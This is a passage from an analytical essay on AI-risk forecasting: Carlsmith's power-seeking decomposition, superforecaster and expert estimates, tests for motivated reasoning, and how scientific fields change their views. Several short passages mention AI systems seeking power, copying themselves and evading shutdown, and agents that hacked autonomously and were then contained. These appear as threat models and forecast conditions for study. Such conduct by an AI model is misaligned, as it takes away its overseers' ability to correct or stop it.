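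The alternative is to reason through what would have to happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same steps, with funding from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

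| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look useful but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
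| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to 0.2%. Their overall estimate is higher because each figure combines many people's answers, and the product of those combined figures doesn't have to match the combined overall estimate.

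The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They disagreed with him about whether the failures would be severe, whether people would contain them, and whether losing power would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values. Using the same six steps didn't bring the two sides to agreement. In relative terms, the gap between 5% and 1% is a little smaller than the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, though it is larger with Carlsmith's later figure. Carlsmith is only one person, and the superforecasters may have used base rates to fill in the steps, but the result suggests that differences in method can't fully explain the disagreement.

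Some people who worry about AI risk think a list like this makes the risk look too small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the steps should describe how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might fail to avoid catastrophe. Nate Soares has a similar objection. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps might give each a 50% chance. They would then put the risk at about 6% if catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, but about 94% if survival requires four things to go right.

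In a forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that splitting an argument into stages can mislead people, but pointed out that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true. He added an appendix that restates the argument in fewer steps and from both directions.

### What each group found extraordinary

Participants in the 2023 study argued about the same thing. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi named the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Three skeptics said they disagreed with the other side mostly because they thought extinction would need a long chain of events. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds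 of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines much smarter than themselves.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and doubted that arguments with many logical steps help much with forecasting. Blake, a skeptic, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Gus had come to distrust thought experiments after spending time on them at college. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to help.

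But the concerned group also had a base rate, drawn from a different set of cases. They pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. This base rate also influenced the participant who lowered an estimate after learning more about such extinctions.

Carlsmith, who is himself worried, acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. A skeptic can accept that intelligence matters and still think these are poor cases to reason from.

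### Who has to make the long argument?

The concerned group may rely on long arguments because of what they believe, regardless of which method they would otherwise prefer. One reader of the study's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum listed things that have never happened, such as a cheap, easily copied technology killing more than a million people. A skeptic only needs to cite the list, while someone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which takes several steps.

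Another reader, a superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, thought this was probably right but didn't think it helped the concerned group. In his view, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so people who want the truth should mostly avoid positions that need one. He suggested that studying philosophy teaches this, since the subject is full of arguments that convince hardly anyone except their inventors. He found a much shorter argument more persuasive: if we create agents more powerful than ourselves, they could end up in charge.

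Trusting base rates is reasonable for most predictions, but it would have failed on global warming. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, when nobody could point to a previous case of people heating the planet. They were right because each step rested on physics that others could test. Many steps in the argument about AI risk don't yet have that kind of support, although experiments on AI systems can test some of them.

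Transcripts of people arguing about AI suggest that the two sides' methods are more alike than they sound. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show about technology and science. Their September 2026 version covers episodes up to March 2026. On existential risk, they compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs had contradictory conclusions. They then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else:

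| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers seldom disagreed about current facts or values, relative to how often they mentioned them. Koçak and colleagues think the dispute over existential risk is mostly about whether AI is something its makers design and can control, or something whose abilities and failures emerge unpredictably.

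Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If pessimists were people who love long arguments, the gap should be wider. On any given topic, the two sides also used a similar mix of claims. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI, both appealed to precedent. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough in history has produced countermeasures, and Yampolskiy relied on the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely.

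Podcast guests aren't typical researchers, and the language models had to infer many of the premises. Two human reviewers had no objections to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which is reassuring about accuracy. However, the analysis covers only what people said, and someone protecting her standing would also talk about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about motives, but warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity.

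### Has the method become a badge?

If both sides use precedent and theory, they may differ partly in which one they are proud of. A superforecaster earns the title through accurate forecasts, and her peers associate that accuracy with habits such as starting from a base rate. They will probably still think of her as careful if she raises her estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% and says that she adjusted for new evidence, but they may doubt her judgment if she says that an argument about the goals of future machines convinced her to ignore base rates.

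AI safety researchers value each other for detailed models of how AI systems learn and fail. A researcher can lower her risk estimate because of policy news, as three concerned participants did in 2023. But if she announces that arguments like hers usually turn out to be wrong, she casts doubt on her own papers and her friends'. A change of method also affects many estimates at once. It should therefore damage her standing more than a change in one estimate, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

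People who have used a method successfully for years shouldn't drop it just because one argument sounds convincing. Neither group's method has a track record on questions about 2100, so refusing to switch isn't necessarily a sign of loyalty to the group.

The labels themselves can also win approval. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo studied the research on superforecasting and urged people to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked them to stop using the phrase. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, following expert surveys, correcting for bias by instinct and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a real set of comparable cases, and called the phrase an "applause light",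 a phrase people use because listeners approve of it.

This was on LessWrong, where many people are worried about AI, so appealing to the outside view doesn't by itself mark someone as a skeptic. His lists include deferring to the many as an outside view and deferring to the few people one trusts most as an inside view. A person who says she is using either view may therefore only be saying which group she trusts.

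Some LessWrong users defended the distinction. One reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view often improves his predictions, and that people don't give up words like "truth" and "capitalism" just because they are misused. Another still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo thought the milder advice to say exactly what one means was sensible, but he stood by his original proposal. The milder advice seems enough, because it would replace "the outside view is against it" with a claim that a critic can check, such as "none of these 1,000 technologies caused extinction."

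### Testing for loyalty to a method

One test is whether people prefer the same method on unrelated topics. A reader of the 2023 study suggested that if the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, they could be engaging in special pleading for an idea they are attached to. If they trust such arguments on every topic, they might be wrong but aren't necessarily biased. Rosenberg and colleagues also want to know whether the groups would differ in the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments more tend to be more accurate.

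The other topics would need to have about as few precedents as AI. A safety researcher who uses base rates for elections and theory for AI may only be responding to the fact that there have been many elections. A fairer test would use subjects such as engineered pandemics or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and include some on which her usual method leads to an answer her friends would dislike. The same goes for skeptics. A forecaster who trusts historical trends when they show slow economic growth should also take them seriously when they show rapid progress in AI. The podcast transcripts could help, because optimists about jobs often argue that new technology has always created new work. A researcher could check whether guests who rely on precedent about jobs also rely on it about extinction.

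The other test is whether a preference survives a poor record. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her method gets 70% of yes-or-no questions about AI right, and thinks that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. If it then gets only 3 out of 10 right, her confidence should fall to about 24%, because that result is about 13 times as likely if the method is no better than a coin toss than if it gets 70% right. If she is still 80% sure and can't say what was unusual about those questions, she is probably defending the method for some reason other than its accuracy.

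However, people are good at finding something unusual. During the Cold War, Tetlock saw both hawks and doves fail to foresee Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and once the reforms began, hawks tended to dismiss them as a trick. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, part of the remedy is to enjoy being wrong and learning from it as much as being right. That is hard for someone whose reputation depends on a theory. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson notes that Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part. Hanson suspects that most people who fund prestigious academics care little about their accuracy, so the academics can claim to be accurate with little fear of being tested.

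Forecasters, by contrast, publish their scores, which should make them quicker to abandon a method that fails. But Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust one side's estimate for the end of the century if that side proves mostly right about 2030. A person could admit that her method had done badly on short-term questions and still have an honest reason to keep it for long-term ones. She would be more believable if she had given that reason before she saw the scores.

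## How could motivated reasoning be told apart from different starting beliefs?

Suppose two forecasters each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a testing institute then reports an alarming result. A careful institute would have an 80% chance of getting this result if the world is headed for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who trusts the institute should raise their estimate to 31%, but both forecasters raise theirs to only 15%.

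The first forecaster thinks the institute is as likely to be careless as careful, and that a careless institute would report something alarming 80% of the time whether or not catastrophe is coming. For her, the report was 80% likely if catastrophe is coming and 50% likely if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 1.6 and makes 15% the right answer. The second forecaster started with no such doubts. But his colleagues would think less of him for taking the report seriously, so he looks for flaws until the report seems about a third as strong as it should. If asked, both forecasters will sincerely say that the institute is careless.

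A formula shows why an observer can't tell them apart:

change in log odds = λ × log(likelihood ratio)

Here λ is the weight a person gives to evidence, which is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' theorem. Both forecasters' log odds rose by 0.47. Her weight was 1 and her likelihood ratio was 1.6, while his weight was 0.34 and his ratio was 4. A weight of 0.2 and a ratio of 10.5 would also fit. The observer sees only the 0.47, which isn't enough to determine both the weight and the ratio. Watching more updates doesn't help as long as each person's ratios stay private.

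This is the general form of the objection to Kahan's classic experiments. A researcher can get around it by using evidence whose likelihood ratio is known, by changing what people stand to lose without changing the evidence, or by having people state their likelihood ratios before they see the evidence.

### News that should change nobody's mind

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people news with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, the year before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to choose a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies, and participants had to say how likely the source was to be truthful.

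One test asks people for a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message, from either a truth-teller or a liar, saying that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. They should think both sources were equally likely to send that message, so it gives them no evidence about which one did. If a Republican trusts the message more when it says that murders rose under Obama, his prior beliefs can't explain the difference, because his guess already reflects them.

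Thaler adds a term for motive to Bayes' theorem:

log odds after = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

Here the claim is that the source is honest. m is how much more attractive the message makes it to believe this, and φ is how easily the person gives in to that attraction. When the ratio is 1, the middle term is zero, so any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term.

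The experiment ran in 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 987 Americans passed its attention checks. Participants thought messages favoring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favoring the other party, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. Accurate answers raised a participant's chance of a $10 bonus, so participants probably weren't just expressing support for their party. Thaler got the same result from a new sample a year later.

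The messages also moved participants' guesses further apart. When participants could revise their guesses, they more often moved away from the average than toward it, although they had learned nothing.

A version for AI researchers would need numbers that the organizer knows but few participants do, such as how often a particular system tried to avoid shutdown in a series of tests. Judging by the precision of Thaler's estimate, about 30 people from each community, answering nine questions each, would be enough to detect a 9-point gap. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 275 people from each. This is probably the most practical of the tests here for small communities.

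Thaler's test could mislead because it relies on an assumption about which answer each person wants to hear. That is easy to guess for Democrats and Republicans, but harder for a safety researcher. She might like to hear that AI systems resist shutdown more often than she guessed, because it vindicates her work. She might also hate to hear it, because it means she is in more danger. If the two motives cancel out, she will look unbiased. The test also can't detect a forecaster who gives all evidence, welcome or not, a third of its proper weight, because the correct update in the test is zero and underweighting doesn't change that.

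### The same evidence with different stakes

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to set loyalty aside. In a 2015 study by John Bullock and colleagues, small payments for correct answers removed more than half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Paying people to admit when they didn't know removed about 80% of it. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported a similar result that year for questions about the economy, and found that asking people to be accurate also reduced the bias.

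A researcher could ask AI experts for forecasts that resolve within a year and pay a random half of them for accuracy. If safety researchers and machine learning researchers disagreed less when paid, some of their disagreement would have been for show. If they disagreed just as much, they might be honest, or they might be biased without knowing it, in which case paying them wouldn't remove the bias. The payments would also have to be large enough to interest people with high salaries.

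If the two communities' answers differ by half a standard deviation and payment halves that difference, the test would need about 500 people in each of four groups (paid and unpaid, from each community) to detect the change reliably. The 2022 tournament had fewer than 90 superforecasters.

For questions about 2100, the tournament's organizers scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts rather than on accuracy, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. High scorers were less worried about AI. Among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

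This might mean that better forecasters see less danger. But the scoring rewards people for knowing what their peers think, which someone who wants to stay in good standing would also be good at. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

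Researchers can also change the stakes by attributing the same proposal to a different source. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told them which party supported it. They mostly agreed with their own party, even when the policy clashed with their ideology, and denied that the party had influenced them. But Bullock (2011) found that people given a fuller description of a policy relied on its content at least as much as on the parties' positions.

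In a test about AI, half the readers of an essay on shutdown could see a safety researcher's name on it, and the other half a superforecaster's. About 175 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But an author's name is also evidence. The first forecaster in the opening example would react to the name as strongly as the second, because she sincerely thinks some people's work is careless. The test is therefore more convincing with an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as a calculation. To avoid deceiving anyone, two people from opposing camps could write the essay together, and each reader could see only one of their names.

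Researchers can also remind people of their identity, or try to make it matter less. Kerrie Unsworth and Kelly Fielding (2014) found that reminding right-leaning Australians of their political identity made them less inclined to believe that humans cause climate change. The usual way to weaken identity is self-affirmation, in which people write about something else they value so that unwelcome evidence feels less threatening. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) combined studies by several teams and found that self-affirmation had little effect on political beliefs.

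A survey could easily test whether reminding AI researchers of their community changes their answers about risk. It could ask half of them which community they belong to before asking about the risk, and ask the other half afterward. With about 1,600 people, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, it could detect a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. But researchers who get the survey because they published at NeurIPS already know they are being asked as AI researchers, so their identity might affect the answers in both groups even if the reminder made no difference.

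Finally, a researcher could tell a randomly chosen group of forecasters that their estimates will appear beside their names. Something similar happened at the US Federal Reserve in 1993, when members of its interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman afterward.

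If named forecasters stayed closer to their community's usual estimate than anonymous ones, some of them would probably be hiding their views, though they might also have thought harder to avoid looking foolish in public. This comparison can't detect motivated reasoning in forecasters who sincerely believe the estimates they give.

No published study seems to have used any of these tests on AI risk. Field's experiment with short readings comes closest, but it varied what people read and not what they stood to lose by agreeing.

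### What people said would change their minds

Some of the data for a better test already exist. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how worried they would be if particular events happened by 2030. Each answer reveals the likelihood ratio that the person gives the event. If the event happens and the person makes a new forecast, anyone can calculate the weight:

λ = actual change in log odds ÷ change in log odds stated in advance

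Gus, a skeptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%, predicted going to 5% if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. If that happened and Gus went only to 1%, λ would be 0.3, meaning that Gus made about 30% of the predicted change in log odds. A different prior couldn't explain the shortfall, because the comparison is with Gus's own earlier prediction.

Advance statements can also clear people of suspected motivated reasoning. Ume, from the concerned group, said the same finding would lower Ume's estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that people were unlikely to test such a powerful system openly, and that a system willing to demonstrate these abilities safely would most likely share human goals. Observers might suspect rationalization if they saw Ume relax after such alarming news, but Ume had explained the reason years earlier.

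These are the medians for four of the events, with the concerned group's first and the skeptics' second:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it happening | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 17.8%, 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
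| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80%, 10% | 21%, 0.10% | 21%, 0.10% |

The first event has arguably happened. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the question's definition, which covers the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after discovering what they had done, according to its technical report. If containing the agents counts as trying to disable them, the median skeptic's estimate should now be about 0.2%, twice what it was in 2023, and the median concerned participant's should be about 30%.

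The second event has come closer. METR's August 2026 report on the hack describes about 700 agents taking part. However, nobody seems to have announced that an AI system has all three abilities the question requires.

The third event may be close too. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which was also behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. A question about those equations is on the list, so the event will have happened if experts accept the claim as a solution. The skeptics had considered this event more likely than the concerned group did, and had said that it would hardly affect their estimates. If they then barely changed their estimates, critics might accuse them of moving the goalposts, but they would be doing what they had said they would do.

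The fourth hasn't happened. The Associated Press described the accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 as an agreement to "self-police". This changes neither group's median, but it matters for one concerned participant. That person went from 21% to 18% in 2023 because the EU and the US seemed likely to adopt regulation that would meaningfully reduce the risk. The EU has passed an AI law, though it has delayed parts of it, and the US still relies largely on voluntary promises at the federal level. If the participant lowered the estimate because of expected regulation, it should since have risen by some of those 3 points. Leaving it at 18% would mean accepting good news about policy while ignoring bad news, which isn't following the evidence.

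All of this needs new forecasts from the same people, and nobody seems to have published any. The institute could get them with a short survey, but the answers would be hard to interpret because it had asked about the METR finding twice and got different results. The median skeptic would go to 0.25% according to the ten-minute answers and to 1% according to the hour-long ones. A skeptic who ended up at 0.25% after a real finding might therefore have updated as they predicted in one answer but not in the other.

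People also imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects AI to be safe may picture a finding that meets the criteria only on a technicality. James, a skeptic, said in advance that an AI might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the finding would probably lead people to build stronger safeguards. If he later dismissed a weak result for those reasons, he would be consistent with what he had said. A new survey should ask people how closely the real event resembled the one they had imagined, preferably before asking for their new estimates.

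Two skeptics said that the METR finding wouldn't change their estimates at all. The formula can't be applied to them because it would require dividing by zero, and nothing they do later could count as breaking their word. They may sincerely see no connection between the finding and extinction. But someone who wanted to protect a belief could also rule out in advance anything that might count against it.

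One skeptic saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. Without waiting for any event, this person realized that the current forecast must be too low and decided to raise it tenfold. The reasoning is sound because, under Bayes' theorem, people can expect to change their minds, but not in a particular direction on average. Anyone who does expect such a shift should adjust their forecast now. A group whose forecasts keep moving the same way after each surprise has therefore probably been reacting too little each time.

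### How forecasters have responded to surprises

AI progress has surprised both superforecasters and experts since the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years earlier than the superforecasters had expected and five years earlier than the experts had.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's short-term accuracy. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI questions, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better should have become about 79% confident in the experts from the Olympiad result alone, because the experts had given it almost four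 times the probability.

That doesn't make the experts right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the topics in the review, which found no clear link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, and the institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating it.

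The superforecasters seem to have responded to the surprises, at least on timing. The institute's 2026 panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, so the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress, as they did on software tasks. These forecasts can't show that any individual from the 2022 tournament changed their mind, but they are hard to reconcile with a group that defends a belief in slow progress regardless of the evidence.

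Participants in the tournament also made advance statements that can help show whether their estimates of extinction risk have kept up. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters answered a survey afterward. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the 20 or so AI experts who answered, the median rose from 2% to 6% on the same condition.

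These answers imply an update that someone could check. A superforecaster who held both median views can't have thought AGI by 2070 was more than 22.5% likely, because a 22.5% chance of AGI with a 1% risk of extinction already accounts for the full 0.225% extinction estimate. The median expert on the 2026 panel saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If superforecasters agree, and expect AGI by 2047 in half of those cases, they give it at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If they still put the risk at 1%, their extinction estimate should now be at least 0.4%, nearly twice what it was.

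The calculation is rough, because the two surveys used different definitions of AGI and a group's medians may not describe any one person in it. But 78 people are a much better sample than 11, and researchers would only need to ask them how likely they now think AGI is by 2070 and extinction is by 2100. If their estimate for AGI has doubled and their estimate for extinction hasn't changed, they may have found new reasons to think that AGI is safe. They should be able to say what those reasons are and when they learned them. If they can't, loyalty to a skeptical reputation becomes a more plausible explanation, but so does never having revisited their old extinction estimate.

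In 2022, the organizers asked superforecasters and experts where an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers should go to reduce threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, which is one sign that the superforecasters weren't protecting a reputation for dismissing AI.

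## Will views change through new entrants rather than changed minds?

A group's typical estimate can change even if no member changes their mind, because people join and leave. The physicist Max Planck thought science mostly progressed this way. He wrote in his autobiography that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they die and a new generation grows up with the idea, a view often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". If opinion about AI risk changes in the same way, what students come to believe matters more than whether anyone persuades a committed opponent.

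Planck was writing about disputes in which he turned out to be right. Nobody knows yet which side is right about AI, so turnover in the field could just as easily spread a false view as a true one.

### Do older scientists hold out?

Planck's own experience fits his principle poorly. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, but the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that this work won general acceptance in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older.

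David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle in 1978 on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Most had accepted evolution by 1869, and age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The few holdouts were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study that followed the writings of 78 scientists over the same decade and similarly found that age made no difference to whether they accepted evolution.

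Messeri's study covered 96 North American earth scientists in the 1960s, when geologists came to accept that the continents sit on moving plates. Before 1966 most of them thought the idea was absurd. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. After strong evidence appeared in 1966 and 1967, the gap shrank and then reversed. Messeri's explanation is that backing an unaccepted idea can damage a career, so people with secure jobs adopt it first, and younger scientists adopt it faster once it is respectable. However, he judged people's views by their publications, and some young geologists may have believed in moving continents for years before they dared to say so in print.

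In *How does a new theory come to be accepted?*, Wray (2011) also examines the geologists and reviews evidence against the historian Thomas Kuhn's claims about the roles of younger and older scientists.

Other research gives Planck's claim more support. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* compares biomedical papers published since 1946 and finds that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas, especially when a young first author works with an experienced last author. But a biologist can try a new idea without giving up an old one, so this is a weaker test of the claim than the acceptance of Darwin's theory or continental drift.

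The closest parallel comes from machine learning itself. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognized images much better than earlier methods, and the field turned to deep learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the leading conferences in the previous decade. Those who were already successful, or belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Scientists who stuck to their old topics tended to publish more, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Bao and colleagues suggest that the change devalued what established researchers knew, which made room for lower-status researchers without anyone leaving.

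This is evidence that eminent machine learning researchers can be slow to adopt a new idea that threatens their expertise. But researchers who switched to deep learning could expect more citations within a few years, while those who decide that AI is dangerous can expect no such reward unless they move into AI safety.

The studies of Darwin's theory, continental drift and deep learning also share a selection bias, because all three ideas prevailed. Scientists are often slow to accept ideas that turn out to be false, too, but nobody calls them stubborn for it.

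### When an eminent scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars were still alive:

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
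|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only papers among the most cited 1% | +38% |
| Total | +5.2%, which could be due to chance |

Most of the extra papers came from scientists, not necessarily young, who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on different literature and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

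The stars don't seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous person. The increase was largest where the star had been especially accomplished, which fits this explanation.

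The study measures who enters a field and what they build on, not whether anyone changed their mind. The newcomers didn't necessarily contradict the star, and an indirect test suggested that their papers added new ideas without replacing the old ones. The result therefore supports Planck's belief that departures make room for new people, but it can't show that the star's allies couldn't be convinced.

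### A field that doubles

Death and retirement are slow, but a field that grows quickly can change its average view within a few years. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, used a formula that separates the effects of people arriving, people leaving and people changing:

R × change in average = i × (entrants' average − old average) − e × (leavers' average − old average) + r × (average change among those who stay)

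R is the group's new size divided by its old size, and i, e and r are the numbers of entrants, leavers and stayers, each divided by the old size.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 20% are seriously worried about an AI catastrophe. Over four years 100 people leave, of whom 10% are worried, and 1,100 arrive, of whom half are worried. Nobody who stays changes their mind. The field has doubled, so R is 2, and

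2 × change = 1.1 × (50% − 20%) − 0.1 × (10% − 20%) + 0.9 × 0 = 34 points

The worried share has therefore risen from 20% to 37%, almost entirely because of the entrants. If the field had stayed the same size, with 3% of its members retiring each year and the same kind of entrants replacing them, the same rise would have taken about 27 years.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the formula to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors explained more of the change in topics than individual authors changing what they wrote about, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Evidence doesn't constrain novelists the way it does scientists, so the split could be quite different for beliefs about AI. But the method would work just as well on a survey that followed the same researchers over time.

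AI research has grown fast enough that newcomers could shift the field's overall views. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers for its main program in 2020 and 5,290 in 2025. Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 400 people worked in AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Part of that increase probably comes from a more complete count, but if the figures are right, at least 64% of the people working in AI safety in 2025 had joined within the previous three years.

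New entrants make surveys harder to interpret. Between the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, the share of machine learning researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 47% to 51%. If a fifth of the 2024 respondents were new to the field and nobody else had changed their answer, about 67% of the newcomers would have had to give that answer. That seems high but possible. AI Impacts could test this by comparing recent arrivals with everyone else or, better, by asking the same people the same question again.

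### Do the newcomers think differently?

New entrants change a field's average only if they disagree with the people already there. The earlier AI Impacts surveys show little sign of such disagreement, since seniority had almost no effect on the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. But many people who entered the field after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had published too little to be in those surveys. They have also heard famous scientists warn about extinction since they were students, which is the kind of familiarity Planck meant.

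Newcomers may also adopt the views of people already in the field. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) describes a simulation in which scientists influence one another and some of them run experiments. Replacing older scientists with newcomers with less extreme opinions helped a better theory spread, as long as the experimenters trusted their own results enough. But when two theories compete, a scientist new to the field is likely to favor the one most scientists hold.

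On AI risk, the majority view a newcomer meets depends on which community she joins, and she may have chosen that community because she already agreed with it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, 90% of them worried, and 20,000 machine learning researchers, 30% of them worried. The first group then doubles and the second grows by half, and new members of each group are worried at the same rate as existing ones. The overall share of worried people rises only from 33% to 34%, and the gap between the two groups stays at 60 percentage points.

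Outsiders might break this pattern, but Azoulay and colleagues found suggestive evidence that fewer of them enter a subfield when its members collaborate closely or agree on a narrow set of methods, even after its star scientist has died. AI safety is close-knit, so a skeptical economist might well decide to work on something else.

### Eminent researchers who changed their minds

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google at 75 and began to warn the public about AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a system can share what one learns.

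Yoshua Bengio, who had resisted the argument because it cast doubt on the value of his own work, changed his mind at about the same time. That spring he told the BBC he felt "lost". On Planck's account, these two should have been among the last to change their minds, since they had spent decades building the technology they now feared.

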